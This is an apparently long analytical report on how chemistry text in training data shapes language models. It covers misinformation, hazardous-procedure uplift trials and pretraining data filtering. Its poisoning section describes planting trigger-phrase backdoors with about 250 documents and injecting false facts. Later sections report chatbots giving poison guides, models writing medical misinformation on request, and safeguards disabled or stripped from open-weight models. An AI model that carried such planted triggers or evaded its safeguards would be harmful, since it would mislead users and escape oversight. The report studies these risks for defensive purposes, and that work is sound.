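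Chemistry text contains both scattered and repeated errors. Forum posters who misremember a melting point mostly give different wrong numbers, so a model can still give the right number the highest probability even if it appears in fewer than half the posts. The chlorophyll mistake is the same every time, so if half the drawings contain it, the wrong version is as common as the right one. Mathematics is also an easier case, because a model can learn the rules that make a solution correct, whereas it has no such rules for checking a melting point.

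### What planted text shows

Experiments with planted text are useful because the researchers know exactly what they added. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. For Olmo 3 7B, 0.001% of the pretraining text would be 59 million tokens, about eight times as much text as all the Chemistry Stack Exchange threads in ChemPile.

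Alber and colleagues also checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but about one in five of the answers it flagged were not harmful (81.3% precision). A database of hazardous substances could be used in a similar way for chemistry, though only to check claims it covers.

The number of documents can matter more than their share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents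 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This result only partly applies to chemistry. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so no other page contradicted what the model learned about it. In contrast, thousands of correct pages contradict a false claim about a common acid. Far fewer contradict one about an obscure solvent, but the trivia experiments by Kandpal and colleagues suggest that a model seldom learns a fact from a few pages. A model is therefore more likely to learn nothing from an ordinary mistake about a rare compound than to repeat it, unless hundreds of pages contain the same mistake, for instance because many sites copied the same wrong data sheet.

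Tests of general knowledge are a poor way to find such damage. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. On 14,042 MMLU questions, the copy trained on false statements scored only 0.31 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Both copies scored about 4 points below the original model, so the extra training lowered the score far more than the falsehoods did.

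### What later training corrects

Fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned from planted text, even if the fine-tuning data never mentions the subject. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on web text mixed with short exchanges that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples. The table covers models for which the exchanges made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and shows how much more often they preferred the favoured brand than models pretrained without the exchanges.

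| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 709 million | +20.7 points | +0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The larger models kept less than 15% of the effect. This is encouraging, since commercial models are far larger and go through much more fine-tuning. But a preference between two brands is a matter of opinion, and a fine-tuned chatbot may simply have learned to sound neutral. The result may therefore not apply to facts such as melting points, which have no neutral answer.

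Training on true statements corrects a model's answers to direct questions, but it can leave other damage. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. In one experiment, they trained a model on data in which false statements about capitals replaced true ones, then trained it on the true ones. Afterwards it preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, its answers led to the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model trained on the same true statements but never on the false ones reached 88.4%.

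The damage was much smaller when the false statements appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, the model trained on both scored 82.7% in the game. This setup is closer to a web corpus, where a wrong forum post about a common substance sits among many correct pages. The first experiment better matches the case of a rare compound whose only page is wrong. The correction also lowered the game scores of Llama and Gemma models that had not been trained on false statements, so some of the damage may come from heavy training on a narrow subject.

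The effect matters for chemistry because people often need a decision more than a number. A corrected model might give vanillin's melting point as 81 °C but still predict that it will stay solid at 85 °C. A developer who checks only the melting point would miss the error.

Models sometimes repeat a false story without the number that came with it. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had charged only 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, and the larger figure counted everyone who faced legal action of any kind. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, but only 7 of the 15 gave the figure of 183. Similarly, a model trained on a post that recommends one substance as a safe replacement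 for another might repeat the recommendation without the quantities in the post.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has learned the right one. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested models with illogical requests about common drugs. The models did not reliably refuse to write medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to identify the request as illogical. Removing false pages from the corpus would not prevent this error, because it comes from the model's tendency to comply with the user.

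### Harm from wrong chemical advice

In August 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* reported that a 60-year-old man had poisoned himself with sodium bromide. He was worried about the sodium chloride in table salt, and according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he bought the bromide online and went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. Bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning, was once common because doctors used bromides as sedatives.

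The doctors who reported the case could not verify the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows what it told him or whether he left out a warning when he described it. Nothing connects the advice to a particular web page. It could have come from a correct page saying that bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The model may then have applied that fact to food, where the substitution is dangerous. This is the reverse of the vanillin problem, in which a model could apply a warehouse warning to custard.

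One case can't show how often chatbots give dangerous advice. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test, with 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and 404 written scenarios. GPT-4o had the best score on the 632 questions without images, 86.55%. The scenarios were harder, and no model listed more than 70% of the hazards that experts had identified in them. The models did worse on chemistry scenarios than on biology or physics ones. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

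The hazard score depends partly on how much a model writes. GPT-4o-mini came first with 67.85%, ahead of the larger GPT-4o, because it listed more hazards and so matched more of the experts' points. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o did better. A long list can therefore make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, and a worried student may not read all of it.

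Many of the failures were omissions. In a scenario about heating flammable solvents, GPT-4o repeatedly raised the risk of fire but missed burns from hot containers and harm from breathing the vapour. The models averaged 70.31% on the most common hazards but only 52.91% on mistakes in how people carry out the work. A forum post by someone who made such a mistake might describe it, while a Wikipedia article rarely would. The study didn't vary the training text, so it can't show whether such posts would help. In *MiST*, the toxicity and safety score stayed flat after training on the extra chemistry text.

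Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on parts of their benchmark of safety questions, and its scores on the matching test questions rose by about 5% to 10%. On listing hazards, it nearly matched DeepSeek-R1, which is many times larger. These gains may partly reflect practice with the question format.

Retrieval, another possible remedy, made most of the models less accurate, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the safety documents supplied with each question, although accurate, drew the models' attention away from the details of the scenario.

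## Hazardous procedures: what a model could learn and how much it would help

Correct chemical advice can also do harm if the person asking plans to poison or attack someone. Whether that risk justifies leaving pages out of a training corpus depends on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what such a person could already do with a library and a search engine. Researchers have measured uplift more thoroughly for biology than for chemistry, and none of the trials described below varied the model's training text.

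### What makes a procedure dangerous

Much chemistry text is dual-use, meaning it serves legitimate science and could also help someone cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

The amount of practical detail on a page is a better guide to its danger than its subject. For example, a textbook explains that a fat reacts with an alkali to give soap and glycerol, but someone who knows only that will probably make a bad bar of soap. A hobbyist's write-up describes what the mixture should look like at each stage, which oils can replace others, and why the last batch came out greasy. The same sort of detail about a dangerous procedure would help a beginner far more than the chemical equation would.

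Troubleshooting advice can help a beginner succeed where a perfect textbook explanation of the principle might not. As a rough illustration, suppose a procedure has ten steps, a beginner gets each one right 90% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If advice from people who made the same mistakes lets the beginner repair half of them, each step works 95% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%.

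Practical help is hard to detect automatically. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to separate actionable guidance from passive information by searching for keywords. They counted a conversation with a model as instructional if any one of the model's responses contained both a word from a list that included "steps" and a word from a list that included "gram". By this test, 97.8% of the chemical attack plans that people wrote with a model involved technical instruction. However, a cooking recipe could also meet the test, so the figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the instruction was.

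### The argument for uplift

The argument that hazardous text makes a model dangerous has four steps. The text is in the corpus, the model retains it, the model gives it to a novice who asks, and the novice then succeeds at something that would otherwise have failed. The last step is the one that defines uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model and other sources) − P(success with other sources alone)

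Gupta and colleagues judge uplift against other sources, including community forums, web search and published literature. A model that repeats a public forum thread therefore provides uplift only if it makes the thread easier to find, understand or apply.

Text describing hazardous procedures is probably in many training corpora. ChemPile's description mentions no screening for hazards, and a general web crawl includes whatever hobbyists have posted. It is less clear how much a model needs this text. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, cites a study of a commercial drug-discovery model. Researchers changed the model's settings so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. That model searched for molecules instead of answering questions,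 and it did not need forum posts, though someone would still have to make the molecules.

A model probably won't remember a rare procedure because, as the trivia experiments suggested, models seldom learn a fact from a handful of pages, and a procedure contains many facts. If a model recalls each of ten necessary details 90% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. A model with a search tool doesn't need to remember the procedure, because it can read the page when asked.

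### Testing for hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the best-known public test of what a model has retained. It was released in 2024 with 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 408 concern chemistry, 1,273 biology and the rest cybersecurity. To avoid spreading dangerous information, the test leaves out the most sensitive material and asks about closely related knowledge. A high score therefore shows that a model knows material close to a hazardous subject, but not that it could guide anyone through a procedure. Four-option questions can hardly test troubleshooting.

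The chemistry part is also small, with 408 questions. Suppose an ordinary model scores 60% on it and a version trained on filtered text scores 55%. After correcting for guessing, the filtered model kept (55 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 86%, of the ordinary model's knowledge. With so few questions, the margin of error on that figure is about 14 points, so the filtered model could have kept between 72% and nearly all of it. The questions have also been public since 2024, long enough for their answers to reach training corpora.

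Expert review covers more than a multiple-choice test. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped, from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means insights that few experts in the world could offer. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third expert gave it 0.

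Those scores average about 2, which matches no expert's view. Each expert developed a scenario with the model and then rated it, so the disagreement may reflect different scenarios or different skill at asking questions, but three reviewers are too few to tell. The biology panel gave the model a median of 2, which means it provided specific information that saves an expert meaningful time.

Expert ratings can also be misleading about how much a model would help novices. Anthropic's reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and guessed figures for yields and doses. The model gave optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. A plan that looks excellent when an expert uses it may therefore contain mistakes that would cause a beginner to fail.

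### Whether a chatbot gives the answer

Commercial chatbots refuse many dangerous requests but have answered some. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies and researchers who study biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the queries concerned poisons. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

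According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals also block health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not alert the authorities, which the law doesn't require. The company told the *Journal* that it refers queries to the police when it considers them a credible danger.

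The report is good evidence that a widely used model sometimes gave such information, but weak evidence about uplift. Neither account of it describes what the users intended or whether any of them tried to make anything, and people ask about poisons for reasons that include writing crime novels. The word "some" doesn't specify what share of the answers were accurate. Most of the queries concerned poisons, but the reviewers specialized in biology and terrorism and may be less able to judge the chemistry. The accounts also don't trace any answer to a particular kind of web page.

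Safeguards can also have gaps that don't depend on users finding ways around them. Anthropic's classifiers, which block requests for help with biological weapons, did not run on its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. With an open-weight model, users can get answers without a company screening their requests. Pearl notes that techniques exist to remove such models' refusals, after which a user can obtain whatever the model has learned.

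### Whether novices do better with a model

To measure uplift, researchers compare the results of novices who have access to a model with those of novices who don't. Gupta and colleagues ran the only trial covered here with a chemical arm, testing an Amazon model before its release with 527 participants across the four CBRN domains. Those in the chemical arm had passed at least one college-level chemistry course but had not finished a chemistry degree. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attacker, and nobody carried one out.

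One group planned with the model from the start. Two other groups planned with ordinary web search, and one of them returned on a second day to improve its plans with the model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security then rated every plan without knowing who had used the model. The team called a model's effect material uplift if, on any rating, it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared for both new and revised plans.

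| Domain | Plans written or revised with the model | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Experts' estimate that the weapon would be delivered | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical result is the most useful one for people choosing training text. Experts rated the model's chemistry instruction as good as an experienced teacher's in 69% of cases, but people who used the model did not write technically better plans than people who had only a search engine. The information may have been easy enough to find without the model, or the participants may have been unable to turn good instruction into a good plan. In either case, a test of what the model knows would have overstated how much it helped.

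The trial could have missed a moderate effect. It compared 45 new chemical plans written with the model against 92 written without it. Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 100 and have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is then

25 × √(1/45 + 1/92) = 4.5 points

The team also corrected for testing many ratings at once. If there were 20 tests, a difference would need to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. A true improvement of 10 points, which the team would have considered large enough to matter, would reach that threshold only about one time in five.

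For revised plans, the design tends to overstate the model's help instead. The group that returned on the second day had both the model and an extra day to work, and no group revised its plans without a model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. The small operational gain for revised chemical plans, in matters such as avoiding detection, is therefore hard to attribute to the model.

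Amazon retrained the model to refuse the kind of request that led to the radiological result and updated its content filters. In follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

A plan on paper leaves out the hands-on work, where beginners often fail. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a biology laboratory for eight weeks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, including discussion forums, which they could read but not post to. One group could also use the best models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off.

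Only 5.2% of people with models and 6.6% of those without completed the three core tasks. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though even this difference was not quite statistically significant. It also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Models helped people start but often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and the novices couldn't always spot the errors.

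The researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that access to the language models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%, so this estimate implies a rate of 8.7% with the language models, with a range of 4.6% to 15.5%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected.

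Results from computer-based tasks look more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models beat novices with only the internet, and even experts, on security-related biology tasks done on a computer. The two studies are compatible, since a model can answer questions about an experiment that its user still can't perform. An older trial by the research institute RAND, reviewed by Gupta and colleagues, found no significant difference between the biological attack plans of teams with and without a model. It had only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023, so it is of little use today.

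All of these trials are dated. The models that Hong and colleagues supplied are well behind those now on sale, so a small effect in mid-2025 does not rule out a larger one from current models.

### Why the chemical evidence is thinner

Almost every measurement above is stronger for biology than for chemistry. WMDP has three times as many questions on biology as on chemistry. The laboratory trial, the computer-based trial and the RAND study were all about biology. Anthropic's automated tests for Mythos 5.1 cover virology, the design of genetic sequences and evasion of DNA suppliers' screening, with no equivalent for chemistry. An earlier Anthropic system card (from page 120) gives detailed test results for biological risks but not for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks.

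Anthropic says it focused its early evaluations and safeguards on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. That is a reasonable use of limited effort, but it leaves the evidence on chemistry to a few expert opinions and one arm of one trial. Developers cannot assume that chemistry behaves like biology, because in Amazon's trial experts rated the same model's instruction as expert-level far more often in chemistry than in biology.

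Records of actual misuse don't settle the question either. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel, so ordinary questions about poisons would probably not appear.

### Books, materials and practical skill

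Sceptics have three good reasons to doubt that a model's chemistry knowledge matters much. The first is that the knowledge is already public. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. The chemical arm of Amazon's trial supports this, at least for plans.

Public information can still be hard to use. A novice reading a hobbyist board has to find the right thread, understand the jargon and work out which of several replies is correct. A model can explain the jargon and answer follow-up questions in seconds. The Decoder calls it an open question whether this creates new risk or only makes existing information easier to find. The laboratory trial suggests that a model gives some help with getting started, where an unmotivated novice would otherwise give up, but much less with finishing.

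The sceptics' second reason is that materials are hard to get. Governments control many of the chemicals that weapons require, and suppliers may notice an odd order. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), said that materials are a bigger barrier to nuclear and radiological weapons than to biological ones, where security relies more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. The quotation doesn't cover chemical weapons. Extra knowledge adds little if controls on materials stop most attempts to make them, but it adds more if they don't.

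Automated laboratories could weaken those controls. OPCW's expert group notes that customers of a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote users, may never buy or handle the chemicals themselves, so monitoring purchases would miss some of their activity. This is mainly a warning about the future, because such laboratories still mostly serve advanced research. The group cites a RAND count of 15 organisations that run them. With so few, regulators could ask each one to verify its customers and record their orders. Digital records may even be easier to check than purchases of glassware.

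The third reason is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people usually learn by doing. A chemist may know from a change in colour or thickness that something is going wrong without being able to describe the change. If a procedure's success depends on such skill, a model trained on text cannot pass it on. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who succeeded at complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They use it to identify elements of technical success that language models can put into words.

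The case is good evidence that someone outside the profession can succeed, which weakens the sceptics' argument from tacit knowledge. It doesn't show how many others tried and failed. It also supports the sceptics' argument that the information is already available in books, because the attack took place in 2011, long before modern chatbots, and so didn't depend on one.

In the laboratory trial, more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed to grow cells, a task that supposedly depends on skills learned from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People can evidently learn practical skills without a teacher, but video may teach them better than a chatbot does. For chemistry text, this suggests that written troubleshooting is worth worrying about, but also that much of the same help would remain online if it were deleted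 from a corpus.

The replies narrow the disagreement with the sceptics without refuting them. Both sides could accept that a weak model gives a novice little beyond what a search engine does, and that a model able to watch the novice work, spot mistakes and correct them would help a lot. They disagree about how close current models are to the second kind.

### What assessors conclude in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage and use them. It has reached CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists that even a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

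Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1. It treats the model as if it had, using classifiers that check requests in real time, restrictions on who can bypass them, and measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. It considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the September 2026 misuse report placed older models such as Claude Opus 4 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance for current models.

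Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes the system card, agrees with the decision but criticizes Anthropic for not making clear what score would have changed it. Anthropic had already revised the threshold in its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

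One exercise for Mythos 5.2 used a scenario about rare earths, which is closer to chemistry than most of the earlier tests. Of 16 participants, 14 said they could not have done the task within 16 hours without the model. Such statements are a weak measure of uplift. In the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while people with one became less convinced.

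*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision, urges Anthropic to develop new evaluations with third parties, use more human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have similar frameworks that tie releases to risk thresholds, but Gupta and colleagues note that the companies apply them very differently. They cite a review that found no model report that met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

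These thresholds concern catastrophes, which Gupta and colleagues define as 100 or more casualties. Most of the queries in the *Wall Street Journal* report concerned poisons, and poisoning one relative would fall far below either company's threshold. The formal assessments therefore provide little evidence about small-scale poisoning, which may be the most common subject of dangerous chemistry questions and the one where ordinary forum posts are most likely to help.

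The OPCW takes a broader view, because its treaty covers any use of a toxic chemical as a weapon. Its expert group concluded in March 2026 that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design harmful chemicals, and that less dependence on human skill may change the usual signs of a weapons programme. The group did not measure how much AI would help. It recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies offering AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, especially those that don't verify their users, and develop a list of warning signs to help governments recognise misuse.

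The proposed signs include unusual patterns of queries and interest in highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. A toxicology student revising for an exam could easily show both, so interpreting the signs requires knowing who is asking. A developer choosing pages for a corpus does not know whether a future reader will be a student or a poisoner.

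## Filtering hazardous text out before training

Data filtering removes chosen documents or passages from the corpus before pretraining, so it doesn't require a developer to tell which future users are students and which are poisoners. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o and concentrated on hazardous biology. It also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

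Companies publish little about how their filters for hazardous text work. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, points out that no developer reporting this kind of filtering had described its method. Some developers filter only for other things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes filters for personal data and for sexual or other unsuitable content, and leaves the detection of individual harms to future work.

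### From a definition to a test

Before filtering, the developer has to define what counts as hazardous. "Dangerous chemistry" is too vague to settle whether to remove a lecture on how a nerve poison works or a warning about mixing household cleaners. A filter that removed both would remove much of toxicology, but one that removed only complete instructions would leave in the troubleshooting posts that may most help a beginner carry out a hazardous procedure.

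The next step is to collect labelled examples of hazardous and harmless text, and the harmless ones need as much care as the hazardous ones. If they are all novels and football reports, the classifier will learn to recognise chemistry in general, because that is the easiest way to separate the two groups. The harmless examples should include pages that resemble the hazardous text, such as pesticide regulations and exam questions on toxicology.

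The trained classifier scores every page, for example from 0 to 1, and the developer removes the pages that score above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more hazardous pages but also more harmless ones. The classifier must use little compute per page because it has to process the whole corpus.

To test a filter, the developer trains two models from scratch with the same settings, one on the original corpus and one on the filtered corpus. A model trained on less text tends to be slightly worse at everything, so the developer first adds approved text to the filtered corpus until it is as large as the original. If the filter works, the model trained on the filtered corpus does worse on hazardous questions, usually from WMDP, and just as well on ordinary ones. Both scores need the usual correction for guessing.

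### Why most of the removed pages are harmless

A filter that seems accurate can still remove mostly harmless documents. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 100,000 of which contain hazardous procedures, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the removed documents is hazardous, and 5,000 hazardous documents remain.

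A filter that wrongly removes only 1% of a corpus's harmless documents can still remove much of its harmless chemistry, because the mistakes are concentrated on pages that resemble the hazardous ones. Ordinary chemistry pages use the same names of substances, the same units and the same verbs for heating and mixing. Suppose 5 million harmless documents, 0.5% of the corpus, are about chemistry, and the filter wrongly flags 40% of them but only 0.8% of the other harmless documents. Its overall error rate is still about 1%, but the model loses 2 million harmless chemistry documents, which make up 20% of all the harmless documents removed.

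Filtering with a list of forbidden words would remove harmless text and miss some hazardous text. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) searched a multilingual training corpus for the names of chemicals connected with weapons. Names familiar to the general public appeared very often, and most of those mentions probably have nothing to do with making weapons. Rare names with a clear link to weapons also appeared in substantial numbers in languages other than English, so an English list would miss some of the relevant text.

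One remedy is to filter in two stages. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, uses a blocklist to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to review them. If a second stage in the example caught 95% of the hazardous documents and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, the filter would remove about 90,000 hazardous documents and 500,000 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the estimate is optimistic. The harmless documents that reach the second stage include most of the confusing ones, so the classifier will probably clear fewer than 95% of them.

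The text used to refill the corpus also affects how much chemistry the model loses. In the one-stage example, 10 million approved documents chosen at random would include only about 30,000 chemistry pages to replace the 2 million lost. *Deep Ignorance* instead replaces removed documents with similar approved ones, which maintains the share of science text.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the best-known public test of a CBRN filter, compared several ways of scoring documents.

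| Classifier | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | A large model applies written rules about harmful content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned | A small model applies what it learned from labelled examples | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
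| FastText | Looks at words and pairs of words | Far cheaper than the small model |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed names appear in the text | Simple text matching, the cheapest |

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one scored 0.94.

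A score of 0.96 is less impressive when harmful documents are rare in the corpus. If the test set was half harmful and half harmless, and precision and recall were equal, the classifier wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless documents. At that rate, it would wrongly remove 40 million documents in the billion-document example. This estimate is somewhat too high, because the harmless test documents were all about science and a typical web page is easier to clear. But the test was easy in one way, since the prompted classifier ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and judged documents that versions of the same model had written.

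Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier, alone and in combination with others. Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step was counterproductive, because the resulting model scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than a model trained with no filter. The ranking on synthetic documents was therefore a poor guide to which filter would work. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn the distinction from examples.

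The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the target. This checks the classifier's precision but doesn't show how many hazardous documents it missed.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the fine-tuned classifier's filter, and drew on a larger pool of text so that both corpora had the same number of examples. For prose and computer code they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, and turned it into a score:

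score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

A score of 1 means no change. If filtering raised the perplexity from 10 to 10.2, the score would be 0.98.

At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance did not drop significantly on the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, or on prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. More aggressive filtering hurt chemistry and biology most, as the rare-target example would suggest.

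The 2.9-point drop is small in absolute terms, about three more wrong answers per 100 questions. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know an answer, it knew about 12% of the answers without the filter and 8% with it. The unfiltered model was also weak. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 65% to 77% on WMDP's chemistry questions for four more recent models. If a filter cut the share of answers the best of these models knew by the same third, that model would still score about 59%, far above chance.

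Chen and colleagues report a margin of ±0.4 points on both scores, which probably describes variation between repeated runs. It is narrower than the uncertainty from the choice of questions, since the standard error at this score would be about 0.8 points even with all 3,668 WMDP questions. The margin is reasonable for comparing two models on the same questions, but the drop could be noticeably larger or smaller on a new set.

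The reassuring result for ordinary chemistry also has limits. The team pooled MMLU's few chemistry questions with its biology ones, so a loss of a few points in chemistry alone could go unnoticed. A multiple-choice test of school and college chemistry would also miss the loss of practical detail, which a filter aimed at dangerous procedures is most likely to remove from harmless pages.

### Filtering passages instead of pages

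A document filter must keep or remove a whole page, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine. Their definition of medicine covered diagnosis, treatment and disease but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

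Their classifier scores each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may appear on a page about flu or about computers. They tried two ways of handling flagged tokens. Suppose they wanted to filter out melting points, and the classifier flagged the number in "Vanillin melts at 81 °C". With masking, the model reads the number but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the number with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

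Nobody had labelled medical text token by token, so Rathi and Radford derived labels from another model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". A small classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 0.894 on educational web pages and needed a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining.

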